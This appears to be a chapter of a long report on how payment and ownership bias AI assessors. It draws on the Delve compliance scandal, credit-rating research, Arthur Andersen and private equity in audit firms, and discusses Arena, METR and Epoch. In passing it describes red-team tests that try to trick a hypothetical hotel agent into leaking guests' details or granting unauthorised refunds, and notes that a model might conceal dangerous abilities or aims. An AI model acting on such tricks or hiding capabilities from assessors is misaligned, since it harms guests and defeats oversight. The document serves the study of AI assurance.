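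Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers by March 2026. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* puts its prices between $6,000 and $15,000, which implies yearly revenue of roughly $10 million to $26 million if every customer paid every year. For the July investors to triple their money, Delve would have to be worth about $900 million. At $8.75 per dollar of revenue, the price a buyer would pay for fast-growing Tickbox, Delve would need $103 million in yearly revenue. That would take about 6,900 customers at the higher price or 17,000 at the lower one, four to ten times as many as it claimed.

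DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous former client and the main accuser, says in *Delve*, the first of two posts, that the sales team cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 on hearing that the client was considering a competitor. The final offer added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired hackers look for weaknesses. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says that an automated scan replaced the test.

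### What DeepDelver alleged and what Delve admitted

In late December 2025, someone emailed several hundred Delve clients to say that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports was open to the public, and that Delve had written the reports itself. Kaushik confirmed the leak, blamed it on human error, and called the rest false. DeepDelver's post followed in March.

The post analyzes 494 SOC 2 reports from the leak, most or all of them drafts. One clumsy sentence about security software appears in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports give the same test results and the same reasons why four controls could not be tested. One of these reasons is that the company made no significant change to its key staff or their duties during the period. DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its business.

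Delve's strongest answer is that compliance frameworks are standardized, so reports naturally share language. That could explain the sentence about security software, but it does much less to explain the lack of staff changes. If each client had only a 2 percent chance of making such a change in three months, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about 1 in 190. Assuming the files are genuine, somebody almost certainly filled in that result without checking.

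Delve and DeepDelver disagree about whether auditors then did the work. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company supplies software and draft reports, and that licensed, independent auditors test the controls and issue the final versions. Even on this account, the draft report came before the auditors' tests. DeepDelver alleges that the audit firms signed Delve's drafts unchanged, that over 99 percent of recent clients went to two such firms, and that these were Indian operations behind American mailing addresses. Delve replies that its auditors are established firms that other compliance platforms also use. The auditors' working papers would settle the matter, but they aren't public.

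DeepDelver also alleges that the software supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and marked training as complete for employees who had done none. Delve says the minutes and forms were templates for clients to edit.

Kaushik later conceded more in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that Delve had scaled quickly and fallen short of its own standard. He said it was removing audit firms that didn't meet its requirements, stopping all automation that touched audit work, and offering every active customer a free second audit and penetration test. He did not concede that any report was false. He blamed a malicious attacker, who he said had bought Delve's product under false pretenses and stolen its data. Both sides could be right on their main point, since stolen documents can be genuine.

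### Delve's backers, clients and regulators

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory in early April. Captain Compliance quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, explained that founders in the program have to be able to trust each other. By then DeepDelver had also accused Delve of passing off software from another Y Combinator company, Sim.ai, as its own. Kaushik replied that the software's open-source license allowed commercial use. Tan's message fits that dispute at least as well as the one over audits, so the removal is weak evidence about whether Delve's audit reports were sound. Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment in Delve and then restored the main one, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, a university's summary of press reports.

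Delve's clients had trusted it because other clients did, much as Aran and Packin say investors did at FTX. DeepDelver's company had doubts about Delve but reasoned that a supplier good enough for Lovable, the app-building company, must be doing something right. After the post appeared, Lovable and others announced that they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Scape, another client, told its customers in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed independently of Delve. That may well be true, but a discredited report can't show it.

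Captain Compliance found no confirmed lawsuit or regulatory action against Delve as of April 2026. Its site promotes Delve's rival Drata, so it had little reason to overlook one. The site also links Delve to a breach at Mercor, which supplies human workers to AI developers. Mercor now faces a class action, but the complaint the site describes accuses Mercor of poor security. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed report may be legally liable for it.

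The accounting profession responded by changing peer review. The AICPA said it would act against any member who had broken its standards. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA told reviewers in a May 2026 alert that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. When deadlines look unreasonable, a reviewer should compare several reports, often about five, from different partners. Engagements with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests count as failing professional standards. The AICPA also planned to start contacting reviewers in June before they examined a firm that does SOC 2 work.

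Comparing five reports would almost certainly expose copying on the scale that DeepDelver alleges, but it is less likely to catch a firm that copies selectively. If a fifth of a firm's reports came from one template, five chosen at random would include two or more of them only about a quarter of the time. If half came from the template, the chance would be 81 percent.

Investors have kept backing the category. Comp AI, a competitor, raised $34m in September, six months after DeepDelver's post, to move from compliance into continuous security monitoring (Dina, 2026, *Comp AI raises $34m for agentic security compliance*).

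Delve needed to grow fast and marketed itself on speed, which fits the case against growth investment. But Vanta, Drata and Thoropass raised much more venture money without a comparable scandal, and the auditors who allegedly signed off without checking do not appear to have had venture investors. Venture money funded Delve, which brought these auditors clients in bulk. Lax auditors would probably have existed without that money, but they would have found it harder to reach hundreds of customers within two years.

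### Whether cheap audits still help

Software vendors argue that they have brought security controls to companies that could never have afforded an audit. Even DeepDelver's account partly supports them. Each employee spent about two hours securing a laptop, starting a background check and watching training videos. The company passed even though some laptops still lacked disk encryption, but a start-up that had done none of this before was probably a little safer afterward. The accounting firm Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance* also credits such platforms with making evidence easier to gather.

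Suppose 1,000 start-ups each have ten common weaknesses. A strict audit costs $50,000, so only 200 start-ups buy one, and each fixes eight weaknesses, for a total of 1,600 repairs. A lenient audit costs $10,000, so all 1,000 buy one, and each fixes three, for a total of 3,000. The lenient audit fixes more weaknesses, but it also leaves 7,000 in companies with a clean report, compared with 400 under the strict audit. Whether customers are better off with the lenient audit depends on how much of their own checking they skip because of the report.

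There is little evidence on whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches, and it is hard to interpret because companies that seek certificates differ from those that don't and many breaches never become public. The most favorable figure comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that checks five basic protections, such as prompt software updates, and costs a small company a few hundred pounds. The government cites insurance data in which organizations with the scheme's controls made 92 percent fewer claims. Some of that gap must reflect the sort of company that applies, but it is large enough to suggest that a cheap, uniform check of simple protections can work.

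The economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites carrying a privacy seal from TRUSTe, an American certifier, with sites that had none, and found that the certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy by the ratings he used. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's rules admitted them. TRUSTe was a nonprofit until 2008, when it became a venture-backed company. The US Federal Trade Commission later charged that it had skipped promised yearly rechecks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The missed checks began before the investors arrived, which suggests that ownership alone was not to blame.

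Buyers also differ in how closely they check reports. DeepDelver reports that many large companies never opened the SOC 2 report and just ticked a box, while others asked for the penetration test and the risk assessment behind it. The company lost several sales with the second group. In *The Delve Scandal*, Lazzarotti advises clients of the law firm Jackson Lewis to act like the second group. If most buyers did, lenient reports would lose much of their value.

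### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

Two newer certificates apply directly to AI. One is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 that covers how an organization manages AI. It calls for a policy, named people in charge, assessments of risks and of effects on the public, and a way to correct mistakes. A certification body reads the documents first, then interviews staff and samples records. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each of the years between. Certifiers generally base their price on the number of days needed, which grows with the size of the company. For example, ten days at $2,500 a day would cost $25,000.

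An auditor working to this standard would only have to establish that Porter's maker had identified leaks of guests' details as a risk, chosen a response and followed it, and would never need to send Porter a message. Anthropic has held the certificate since January 2025. The certificate gives buyers some reason to think that the company handles AI risks methodically, but it does not show whether a particular Claude model could help with a cyberattack.

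Compliance companies already sell ISO/IEC 42001 as an add-on. Thoropass offers it among more than 30 frameworks and lets clients reuse evidence across them. Reuse makes sense for staff training records or database access lists, but much less for the parts specific to AI. DeepDelver says that Delve gave every client the same ten default risks, and a default list for AI agents might well omit the risk of a stranger talking Porter into a $500 refund.

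AIUC-1, the standard written by the insurance and certification start-up AIUC, requires tests of the agent itself. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, and combines a review of company procedures with simulated attacks. Outside auditors such as Schellman check the evidence. A certificate lasts a year and has no standard public price. The agent must undergo new technical tests at least every three months, and AIUC revises the standard every quarter. If Porter changes weekly, quarterly tests cover four of its 52 versions a year, which is more than an annual audit would cover but still leaves long gaps.

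AIUC has a greater conflict of interest than the payment card council. Both write a standard and approve the auditors who apply it, but AIUC is a venture-backed company that gains from issuing more certificates, while the card brands behind the council earn their money elsewhere. The insurers who cover AIUC's customers help counter that incentive. Demand for the certificates seems real. Lovable, which Delve's sales team used to cite as a satisfied customer, obtained its AIUC-1 certificate five months after the Delve scandal.

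The AICPA has proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, and KPMG expects the new version to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

### What a repeatable test can support

Assessors can sell a test in bulk when they know in advance what failure looks like and can see it from outside. For example, a program can test the claim "Porter never refunds more than $500" by requesting $501 in a thousand ways and checking the account afterward. A program can't test the claim "Porter's maker takes safety seriously" this way, because somebody has to read the records and judge whether the reasons in them are good.

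| Claim | What would support it | Can it be a standard product? |
|---|---|---|
| Porter cannot refund more than $500 | Automated attempts and a look at the payment settings | Yes |
| Porter rarely reveals guests' details in response to known tricks | Hundreds or thousands of scripted messages after every update | Yes, with regular new tricks |
| The version under test is the version guests use | An automatic comparison with the live system | Yes, if the company gives access |
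| Porter's maker investigates incidents properly | Interviews and a sample of past cases | Partly; the judgment takes experience |
| A skilled attacker could not talk Porter into a refund | Experts who adapt as they go | No |
| The underlying model hides no dangerous ability or aim | Access inside the developer, and methods that researchers are still working out | No |

The lower rows require the deeper AI Assurance Levels, where auditors spend months inside a developer. A seller of standard products can be honest about every row by saying which ones it hasn't examined.

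Even claims that suit automated testing need experts to keep the tests current, because attackers and models both change. Suppose a certifier spends $2 million a year on people who invent new attacks for its tests. With 50 clients, that costs $40,000 per client, more than most companies like Porter's maker would pay. With 1,000 clients it costs $2,000 per client, so a large certifier can afford much better tests than a small one. But it could also cut those experts and add $2 million to its yearly profit. Its clients would keep passing, and outsiders might not notice for a year or two that the tests were out of date.

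## Do assessors favor the clients who pay them?

An assessor that lets its tests go out of date is lenient to every client, perhaps unintentionally, but leaving a bad finding out of one client's report is a deliberate choice. A small model with invented numbers shows when that choice is profitable.

Suppose the developer of the model that Porter runs on pays an assessor $500,000 a year. The assessor discovers that the model will help strangers break into hotel booking systems, and the developer would like a report that doesn't mention it. Let q be the chance that reporting the finding loses the client, f the yearly fee, and T the number of years of fees at stake. Let p be the chance that somebody exposes the omission, and R the value the assessor would then lose. Leniency pays when

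q × f × T > p × R

With q at 0.4, f at $0.5 million and T at five years, the assessor can expect to save $1 million by keeping quiet. If p is 2 percent, that saving exceeds the expected loss from exposure only when exposure would cost the assessor less than $50 million. The expected loss is $1.6 million if exposure would cost $80 million, and $0.8 million if it would cost $40 million.

These figures assume that the people who decide whether to be lenient will still own the assessor if the leniency is exposed. Suppose instead that a venture fund owns the $80 million firm and plans to sell it in three years, and that half the chance of exposure falls after the sale. The fund then runs a 1 percent risk of losing $80 million, an expected loss of $0.8 million. It still collects most of the $1 million, partly as fees and partly in the sale price, because the buyer is paying for a client list that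 includes the developer. The planned sale therefore gives the firm a reason to be lenient that it didn't have under owners who meant to stay.

In this model, the client's payment creates the temptation to be lenient, and ownership determines how much of R falls on the people who decide. Valuation matters less than the reputation argument implies, because investors who value an assessor at a multiple of its revenue apply the same multiple to the fees of a client it might lose. If all clients pay the same and exposure would destroy the whole firm, the multiple cancels out, and leniency is profitable whenever the firm has fewer than q ÷ p clients. With the figures above, the threshold is 20 clients, whether the firm is worth $50 million or $5 billion.

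A mass-market certifier like Tickbox has an incentive to loosen the standard for all its clients instead. Suppose a tenth of its clients would fail a strict test and 40 percent of those would leave. Being strict would then cost it 4 percent of its revenue, whatever its size, so loosening the standard is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 4 percent.

Probably few assessors have ever made this calculation deliberately, and many analysts would report the finding however much money was at stake. Bias more often enters when an analyst settles doubts in the client's favor. Most of the evidence on how far payment and ownership bias judgment in practice comes from credit ratings.

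### Charging the borrower

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA down to D for one that has defaulted. The smallest step on the scale, such as from A to A-, is a notch. For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) sold their ratings to investors, who had good reason to want accurate ones. But a subscriber could pass a rating on to somebody who hadn't paid. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) repeats the economist Lawrence White's observation that the agencies stopped charging investors at about the time cheap photocopying spread. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. By 2008, S&P was charging corporate issuers up to 0.0425 percent of the amount borrowed, or $425,000 on a $1 billion bond, close to the estimated price of an AAL-1 audit.

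Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which makes a good test of whether payment affects ratings. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings until July 1974, when S&P also began charging issuers. After that, S&P's ratings rose to match those of Moody's. The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category and cut the interest on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. McGraw-Hill owned S&P throughout, so a change of owner can't explain the rise.

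Higher ratings may still be accurate, however, because an agency that works for the issuer may see documents it could not get from outside. Bonsall's *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same change and finds that the issuer-paid agencies' more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits. Those agencies also became more accurate and timely in predicting default than investor-paid agencies. On this reading, the rise in S&P's ratings that Jiang and colleagues found came partly from better information about the borrowers.

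*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) gives reason to doubt that the information explanation is complete. The study examined $900 billion of loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. For example, on a loan that Walt Disney took out in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A would have left the interest rate unchanged, but a further downgrade to A- would have raised it by one basis point, or up to $225,000 a year. If an agency judges only the borrower's finances, the amount the next downgrade would cost the borrower should not affect the rating.

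Rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost the borrower more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a 26 percent reduction from the average of about 2.6 percent. The effect was stronger for clients that were potentially more profitable to the agency, and for ratings that alone determined the interest rate. Herpfer and Maturana compared downgrades within the same loan over time, so the explanation can't be that sounder companies choose loans with costlier downgrades. They found the same reluctance to downgrade borrowers hit by a collapse in commodity prices, whose trouble would have been hard to hide from the agency.

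The banks that made these loans seem to have known. They charged about 6 percent more than the usual margin on loans with high downgrade costs, and they sold them more often and faster. The extra yield shrank within a year, which suggests that the mutual funds and other investors who bought them noticed less. A hotel chain reading Porter's certificate is in the same position as those investors.

S&P paid nearly $1.4 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its ratings of mortgage securities, and Moody's settled too, but Herpfer and Maturana found no weakening of the effect afterward. Banks, insurers and pension funds work under rules that refer to ratings, so issuers still had to buy them. In the model's terms, R was large in dollars but small compared with the value of the business.

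Charging investors doesn't reliably produce better ratings either. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Investors who already own a bond also gain from a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings favored the interests of the investors paying for them, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Similarly, a hotel chain that has installed Porter in 300 hotels may be reluctant to pay for an unfavorable assessment of it.

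Payment by the assessed company seems to bias judgments in its favor, modestly for ordinary bonds, but it may also produce better information. A randomized experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, also suggests that such payment biases judgments.

### When the client can go elsewhere

A client's threat to leave is more credible when it has good alternatives, so q should rise when a new competitor appears. Becker and Milbourn tested this with the growth of Fitch, long a distant third among the rating agencies. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. They therefore compared how Moody's and S&P behaved in industries where Fitch had gained a lot of market share and in those where it had gained little.

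Where Fitch was strong, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched bond prices less closely. The ratings also distinguished good borrowers from bad ones less well. Where competition was low, companies with a speculative rating (below BBB-) were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated above that line. Where competition was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Ordinary accounting ratios predicted default as well in those industries as elsewhere, so the difference wasn't because default was harder to predict there. Becker and Milbourn suggest that as Fitch took business, the older agencies expected smaller future profits and so had less to lose by damaging their reputations.

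Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute this. They used the same measure of competition, adjusted for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn had also adjusted for industry and had tried to predict Fitch's growth from its position in 1995 alone. Since two careful teams reached different conclusions with the same measure, the effect is probably small or fragile. The contrast between 7.7 and 2.2 comes from one version of the test and deserves caution.

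The evidence is much stronger for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), the securities at the center of the 2008 financial crisis. A CDO collects many loans or bonds and sells claims on them in layers called tranches, with the AAA tranche paid first. A larger AAA tranche makes the deal cheaper for the arranging bank to sell. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009), a draft of a paper published three years later, uses one agency's records on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. It compares the size of the AAA tranche that the agency's own model would allow in each deal with the size the agency approved.

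The AAA tranche the agency approved was larger than the one the model allowed in 84 percent of the deals, and the difference averaged 12.1 percent of the deal. In the fifth of deals where the model allowed the smallest AAA tranches, it allowed 42.6 percent and the agency approved 69.4 percent. In the fifth where the model allowed the largest, the agency added almost nothing. As a result, very different deals ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

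Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by information the model left out that might justify overriding it, such as the experience of the CDO's managers or insurance on the deal. Their published version (2012) reports that deals with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. The 2009 draft also found that before April 2007 only 1.4 percent of the AAA tranches met the agency's own default standard for AAA. If the agency had followed its model and its standards, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB, and the 916 deals together would have been worth about $86 billion less.

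Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011) came closer to isolating the motive by comparing two departments of one agency. The department that rated new deals made more favorable assumptions than the one that monitored existing deals, and the deals it treated most favorably were more likely to be downgraded later. Both departments worked on the same kind of security, but their financial incentives differed.

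CDO arrangers could use their bargaining power in two ways. One was ratings shopping, in which a client approaches several assessors and uses the most favorable. An arranger could run the agencies' software itself before asking for a rating, and if it then disagreed with an agency, it could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another. Shopping doesn't require any agency to be dishonest, because the client discards the strict ones. The other was catering, in which an agency raises its own rating to keep the client. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang's *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P also defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If shopping were the whole explanation, the tranches with two top ratings should have defaulted less often, since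 no strict agency had been dropped.

Clients had less power over the agencies in the ordinary bond market. Moody's and S&P rate essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even when the issuer refuses to pay, because listed companies must publish their accounts. An arranger of CDOs could avoid a rating by withholding the details of the deal. The bias that researchers measure in corporate bond ratings is usually a fraction of a notch, whereas CDO ratings were wrong by several categories. CDOs were also more complicated and depended on house prices, but the arrangers' control over information probably added to the errors.

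### Moody's after its stock-market listing

Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company that had owned Moody's since 1962, spun it off as a separate listed company in October 2000. S&P remained a division of McGraw-Hill. Moody's had been charging issuers for thirty years by then, and both agencies continued to charge them. A difference that opened between the agencies after 2000 therefore can't come from a change in who paid.

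*Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, by Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, compares the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave to the same new corporate bonds. From 1995 to 1999, before Moody's went public, it rated 5,722 bonds an average of 0.302 notches lower than S&P did. From 2001 to 2005, after it went public, it rated 2,783 bonds an average of 0.286 notches higher. The shift of 0.588 notches was worth about 13 basis points in interest, or $260,000 a year on an average bond. S&P's standards showed no change, so the shift came from Moody's. It was larger for big issuers, financial firms, and borrowers just below the next grade, who had the most to gain from a slightly higher rating.

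Fitch's expansion in the same years might explain some of this, but Kedia and colleagues found the same shift in the industries where Fitch's share had changed least. The spin-off seems unrelated to conditions in the rating business, because Dun & Bradstreet was breaking itself up and had already shed several other divisions. It also brought in no new money, since existing shareholders received the Moody's shares. It did change executives' share pay, which had also depended on the results of several unrelated businesses and now depended on Moody's alone. Revenue is easy to measure every quarter, but the accuracy of a rating may take ten years to judge. Former employees told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that Moody's had changed from something like a university department into a company preoccupied with revenue.

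The working paper concluded that Moody's ratings had become less accurate. The published version, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014), makes a weaker claim, that there is little evidence the higher ratings were more informative. This is still evidence against the idea that Moody's gave higher ratings only because it had better information, as Bonsall argued about the 1970s.

The change of owner moved interest costs by about 13 basis points and the change of payer by about 10. The two effects look similar in size, although they come from different studies and different decades. They are not independent, because a listed Moody's that charged investors would have had much less to gain from pleasing issuers. Issuer payment created the incentive to please issuers, and the change of owner seems to have made managers respond to it more.

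Moody's shareholders may also have affected particular ratings. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, and the fund manager Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5 percent of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, identified companies that made up a significant part of either investor's portfolio and compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of their bonds. Among 9,550 new bonds, Moody's rated those of these companies 0.467 notches higher than S&P did, after adjusting for features of the bond and its issuer. When both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's made it 71 days after S&P. The gap was wider for companies in which the two investors held more shares and had held them longer.

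*Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found that Moody's did not favor the same companies before its listing, when neither investor had its stake in Moody's. The favored companies also had no lower expected rate of default. Both findings weigh against the explanation that Berkshire picks strong companies whose merits Moody's sees sooner than S&P. The study found that Moody's favored these companies relative to Fitch as well as S&P.

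This could happen without anyone asking for a favor. Buffett told the crisis inquiry that he had never visited Moody's and didn't know where its offices were. But large investors must disclose their holdings, and a company in Berkshire's portfolio has good reason to tell Moody's about the connection. This matters for Vals, whose lead investor, Andreessen Horowitz, also owns part of OpenAI. The Moody's evidence suggests that staff may favor an owner's interests without being asked, though automatic scoring leaves less room for that than an analyst's judgment does.

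Moody's is only one company, and its new owners were stock-market investors, who had no fixed date by which to sell. Its history is therefore most relevant to an assessor that has already gone public, as Arena might, and only indirectly relevant to one still held by a venture fund.

### Enron's auditor had no outside investors

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, belonged to its partners. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was using partnerships run by its own finance chief to keep debts and losses off its books. Senior Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and they decided to keep it. According to a memo of the meeting, the fees might reach $100 million a year. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's in-house accounting experts,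 objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen staff had shredded documents about the company, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen gave up auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, by which time almost nothing of the firm was left.

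Leniency was not worth the risk for Andersen as a whole. Using the same q and T as before, Enron, a $52 million client, was worth about $104 million to keep. If Andersen was worth even one year's revenue, about $9 billion, leniency paid off only if the chance of exposure was below 1.2 percent. Enron supplied less than 1 percent of Andersen's revenue, but it was most of the job of David Duncan, the Houston partner who ran the account. The model has to be applied to whoever makes the decision, and in a large firm that may be one person who works mostly for one client.

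So partners who expect to stay for a whole career, and who can lose everything, do not always produce honest audits. Some scholars doubt that Andersen was unusual. Eisenberg and Macey's *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (2004) found that Andersen's clients did not have to correct their accounts significantly more often than clients of the other large firms. If that is right, the pressures at Andersen were common to firms that sold both audits and consulting. After the Andersen scandal, Congress banned most consulting for audit clients and created a regulator for auditors. An AI assessor that also sells monitoring software or security advice to the developer it assesses is repeating the arrangement that Congress banned.

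### Private equity in accounting firms

Private equity funds now invest in accounting firms too. These funds buy large or controlling stakes in established companies, often partly with borrowed money, and usually sell within three to six years. *Does Private Equity Investment in Accounting Firms Affect Perceived and Actual Audit Quality?* (Borysoff, Conaway and Riedl, 2024) explains how the deals get around the rule that accountants must own most of a firm that signs audits. Accountants keep the part of the firm that signs audits, while the tax and consulting business goes into a new company that sells a stake to the fund. The same partners usually own shares in both businesses, which share a name and a website.

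In one of the early deals, the private equity firm Lightyear Capital bought a stake of undisclosed size in Schellman, which checks the evidence for AIUC's certificates, in September 2021. By 2023 Schellman had climbed from 65th to 49th among American accounting firms. Its executives have complained about identical cut-price reports and the lack of any mention of independence in the White House accord, so an assessor with private equity backing can at least argue publicly for strict standards. It isn't known whether Schellman's own reports have become better or worse since 2021.

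Private equity ownership of audit firms has spread quickly, though it has barely reached the auditors of the largest listed companies. *Audit Quality*, from IFAC, the international federation of accountants' professional bodies, counts 46 firms with private equity owners that audit listed companies or other organizations of public interest, as of September 2026. These firms have absorbed another 56 such firms.

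Investors already resell accounting firms. The fund New Mountain Capital bought control of Citrin Cooperman in 2022 at about 11 times its yearly operating profit, and less than three years later Blackstone bought in at about 15 times, according to CFO Brew's *Accounting Enters Its Private Equity Flip Era* (2026). For a firm with a yearly operating profit of $50 million, an invented figure, the higher multiple alone would add $200 million to the price. The seller's gain depends heavily on what the next buyer believes about the firm, which can help or hurt audit quality. IFAC argues that a fund must preserve audit quality because the next investor will pay for the firm's reputation, but it also warns that the split usually protects investors from legal liability for a failed audit. In the model, this protection means the owners bear less of R while they still own the firm.

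The Wall Street Journal's *Private Equity Has Closer Ties to Companies Auditors Than Ever Before* (2024) reports that accounting firms generally may not audit their private equity investors or the funds those investors manage. The rules cover the investors' other companies less fully, which is a known weakness. No comparable rule bars AI assessors from assessing even their own investors.

Little is known yet about how private equity ownership has affected the audits themselves. *Financializing the Professions* (Abramova and Barrios, 2025) links more than 3,600 private equity deals with data on staffing, mergers and prices. After a deal, firms grew faster, hired more people and bought firms in other states, and the fees for auditing employee benefit plans rose. Higher fees could reflect more thorough work or just greater pricing power. Borysoff and colleagues (2024) proposed comparing the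 clients of investor-owned auditors with other companies before and after each deal, using share prices and signs of managed earnings, but their paper is only a plan. As a reason to worry, they cite research linking private equity ownership of American nursing homes to thinner staffing and more deaths. Nursing homes are a distant comparison, but an owner of auditors would also look for savings in staff time.

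George Botic, then acting chair of the American audit regulator, told a forum in late 2025 that private equity can pay for technology and recruitment but may gradually lead firms to put profit ahead of audit quality, according to The Trusted Professional, the New York accountants' newspaper.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

The best-known accusation of favoritism in AI assessment concerns Arena's rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed about two million contests on the site and found that a few large developers could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and make only the best one public. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

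Private testing can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and the votes measure each with a random error of about 10 points. The highest-scoring version will then score roughly 20 points above its true level, while a small developer that tests one version gets no such boost on average. The advantage shrinks as users keep voting after the release, but the ranking gets the most attention in the first weeks.

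The paper also estimated that Google's models received 19.2 percent of the contests' data and OpenAI's 20.4 percent, while 83 models with openly downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. A developer that sees more of what users ask can train its next model to please them. Singh and colleagues estimated that even a limited amount of this data could improve results on Arena-style questions by up to 112 percent, though they measured this on a test built from Arena's data, not by users' votes.

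Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. It also argued, as described earlier, that every developer may submit models and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized, so they had a commercial interest in the complaint but also inside knowledge of how the testing worked. Arena said it agreed with some of their recommendations, including a better method of choosing which models to match against each other.

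Only weeks earlier, Arena had publicly embarrassed Meta, one of the biggest companies on the site. Meta had entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, which reached second place but differed from the version that people could download. After users objected, Arena published examples of the contests, said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected, and changed the policy. It then added the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd.

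Fees can't explain the uneven treatment that Singh and colleagues described, because Arena was not yet selling anything to developers. More likely, Arena needed famous companies to take part because visitors came to try their newest models.

In September 2025, Arena launched a paid service for the same companies that use its pre-release testing, which critics had attacked as a privilege. Arena therefore has both of the incentives that rating agencies had, since it needs the companies' cooperation and their fees. However, users soon notice an implausible rank, so p is much higher for Arena than for a safety certifier.

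### Access as payment

An assessor that charges no fees may still lose money if a developer ends its access. Suppose donors give a nonprofit $15 million a year because they value its work inside four developers. If one developer shuts it out and donors then cut their support by a fifth, the nonprofit loses $3 million a year, six times the $500,000 fee in the model. For such an assessor, the value of access can replace the fee f in the model.

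Developers can influence assessors without threatening to end the relationship. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. Even METR, which takes no payment for evaluations, disclosed in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the text. The disclosure let readers discount the report accordingly. Such a review can affect a report even if it changes no words, because an author who expects it may write more cautiously.

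A company that pays for a test can also get access to its answers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that the research group Epoch AI assembled, and could see most of the problems and solutions. A contract kept Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, with a score of about 25 percent on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know who was paying. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open.

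Four months later, Epoch ran its own test of the o3 model that OpenAI had released to the public and published a score of about 10 percent. It offered innocent explanations for the gap, such as a smaller computing budget in the public version or a different selection of problems. Even so, an evaluator that OpenAI funded had published a score far below OpenAI's own. Epoch could do this because o3 was on sale by then, so it didn't need OpenAI's permission to test it, just as S&P doesn't need a company's permission to rate its public bonds. An assessor testing for dangerous abilities in a model that the developer uses only internally does need permission, so its position is closer to that of the agencies that rated CDOs.

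## Does investment concentrate the market?

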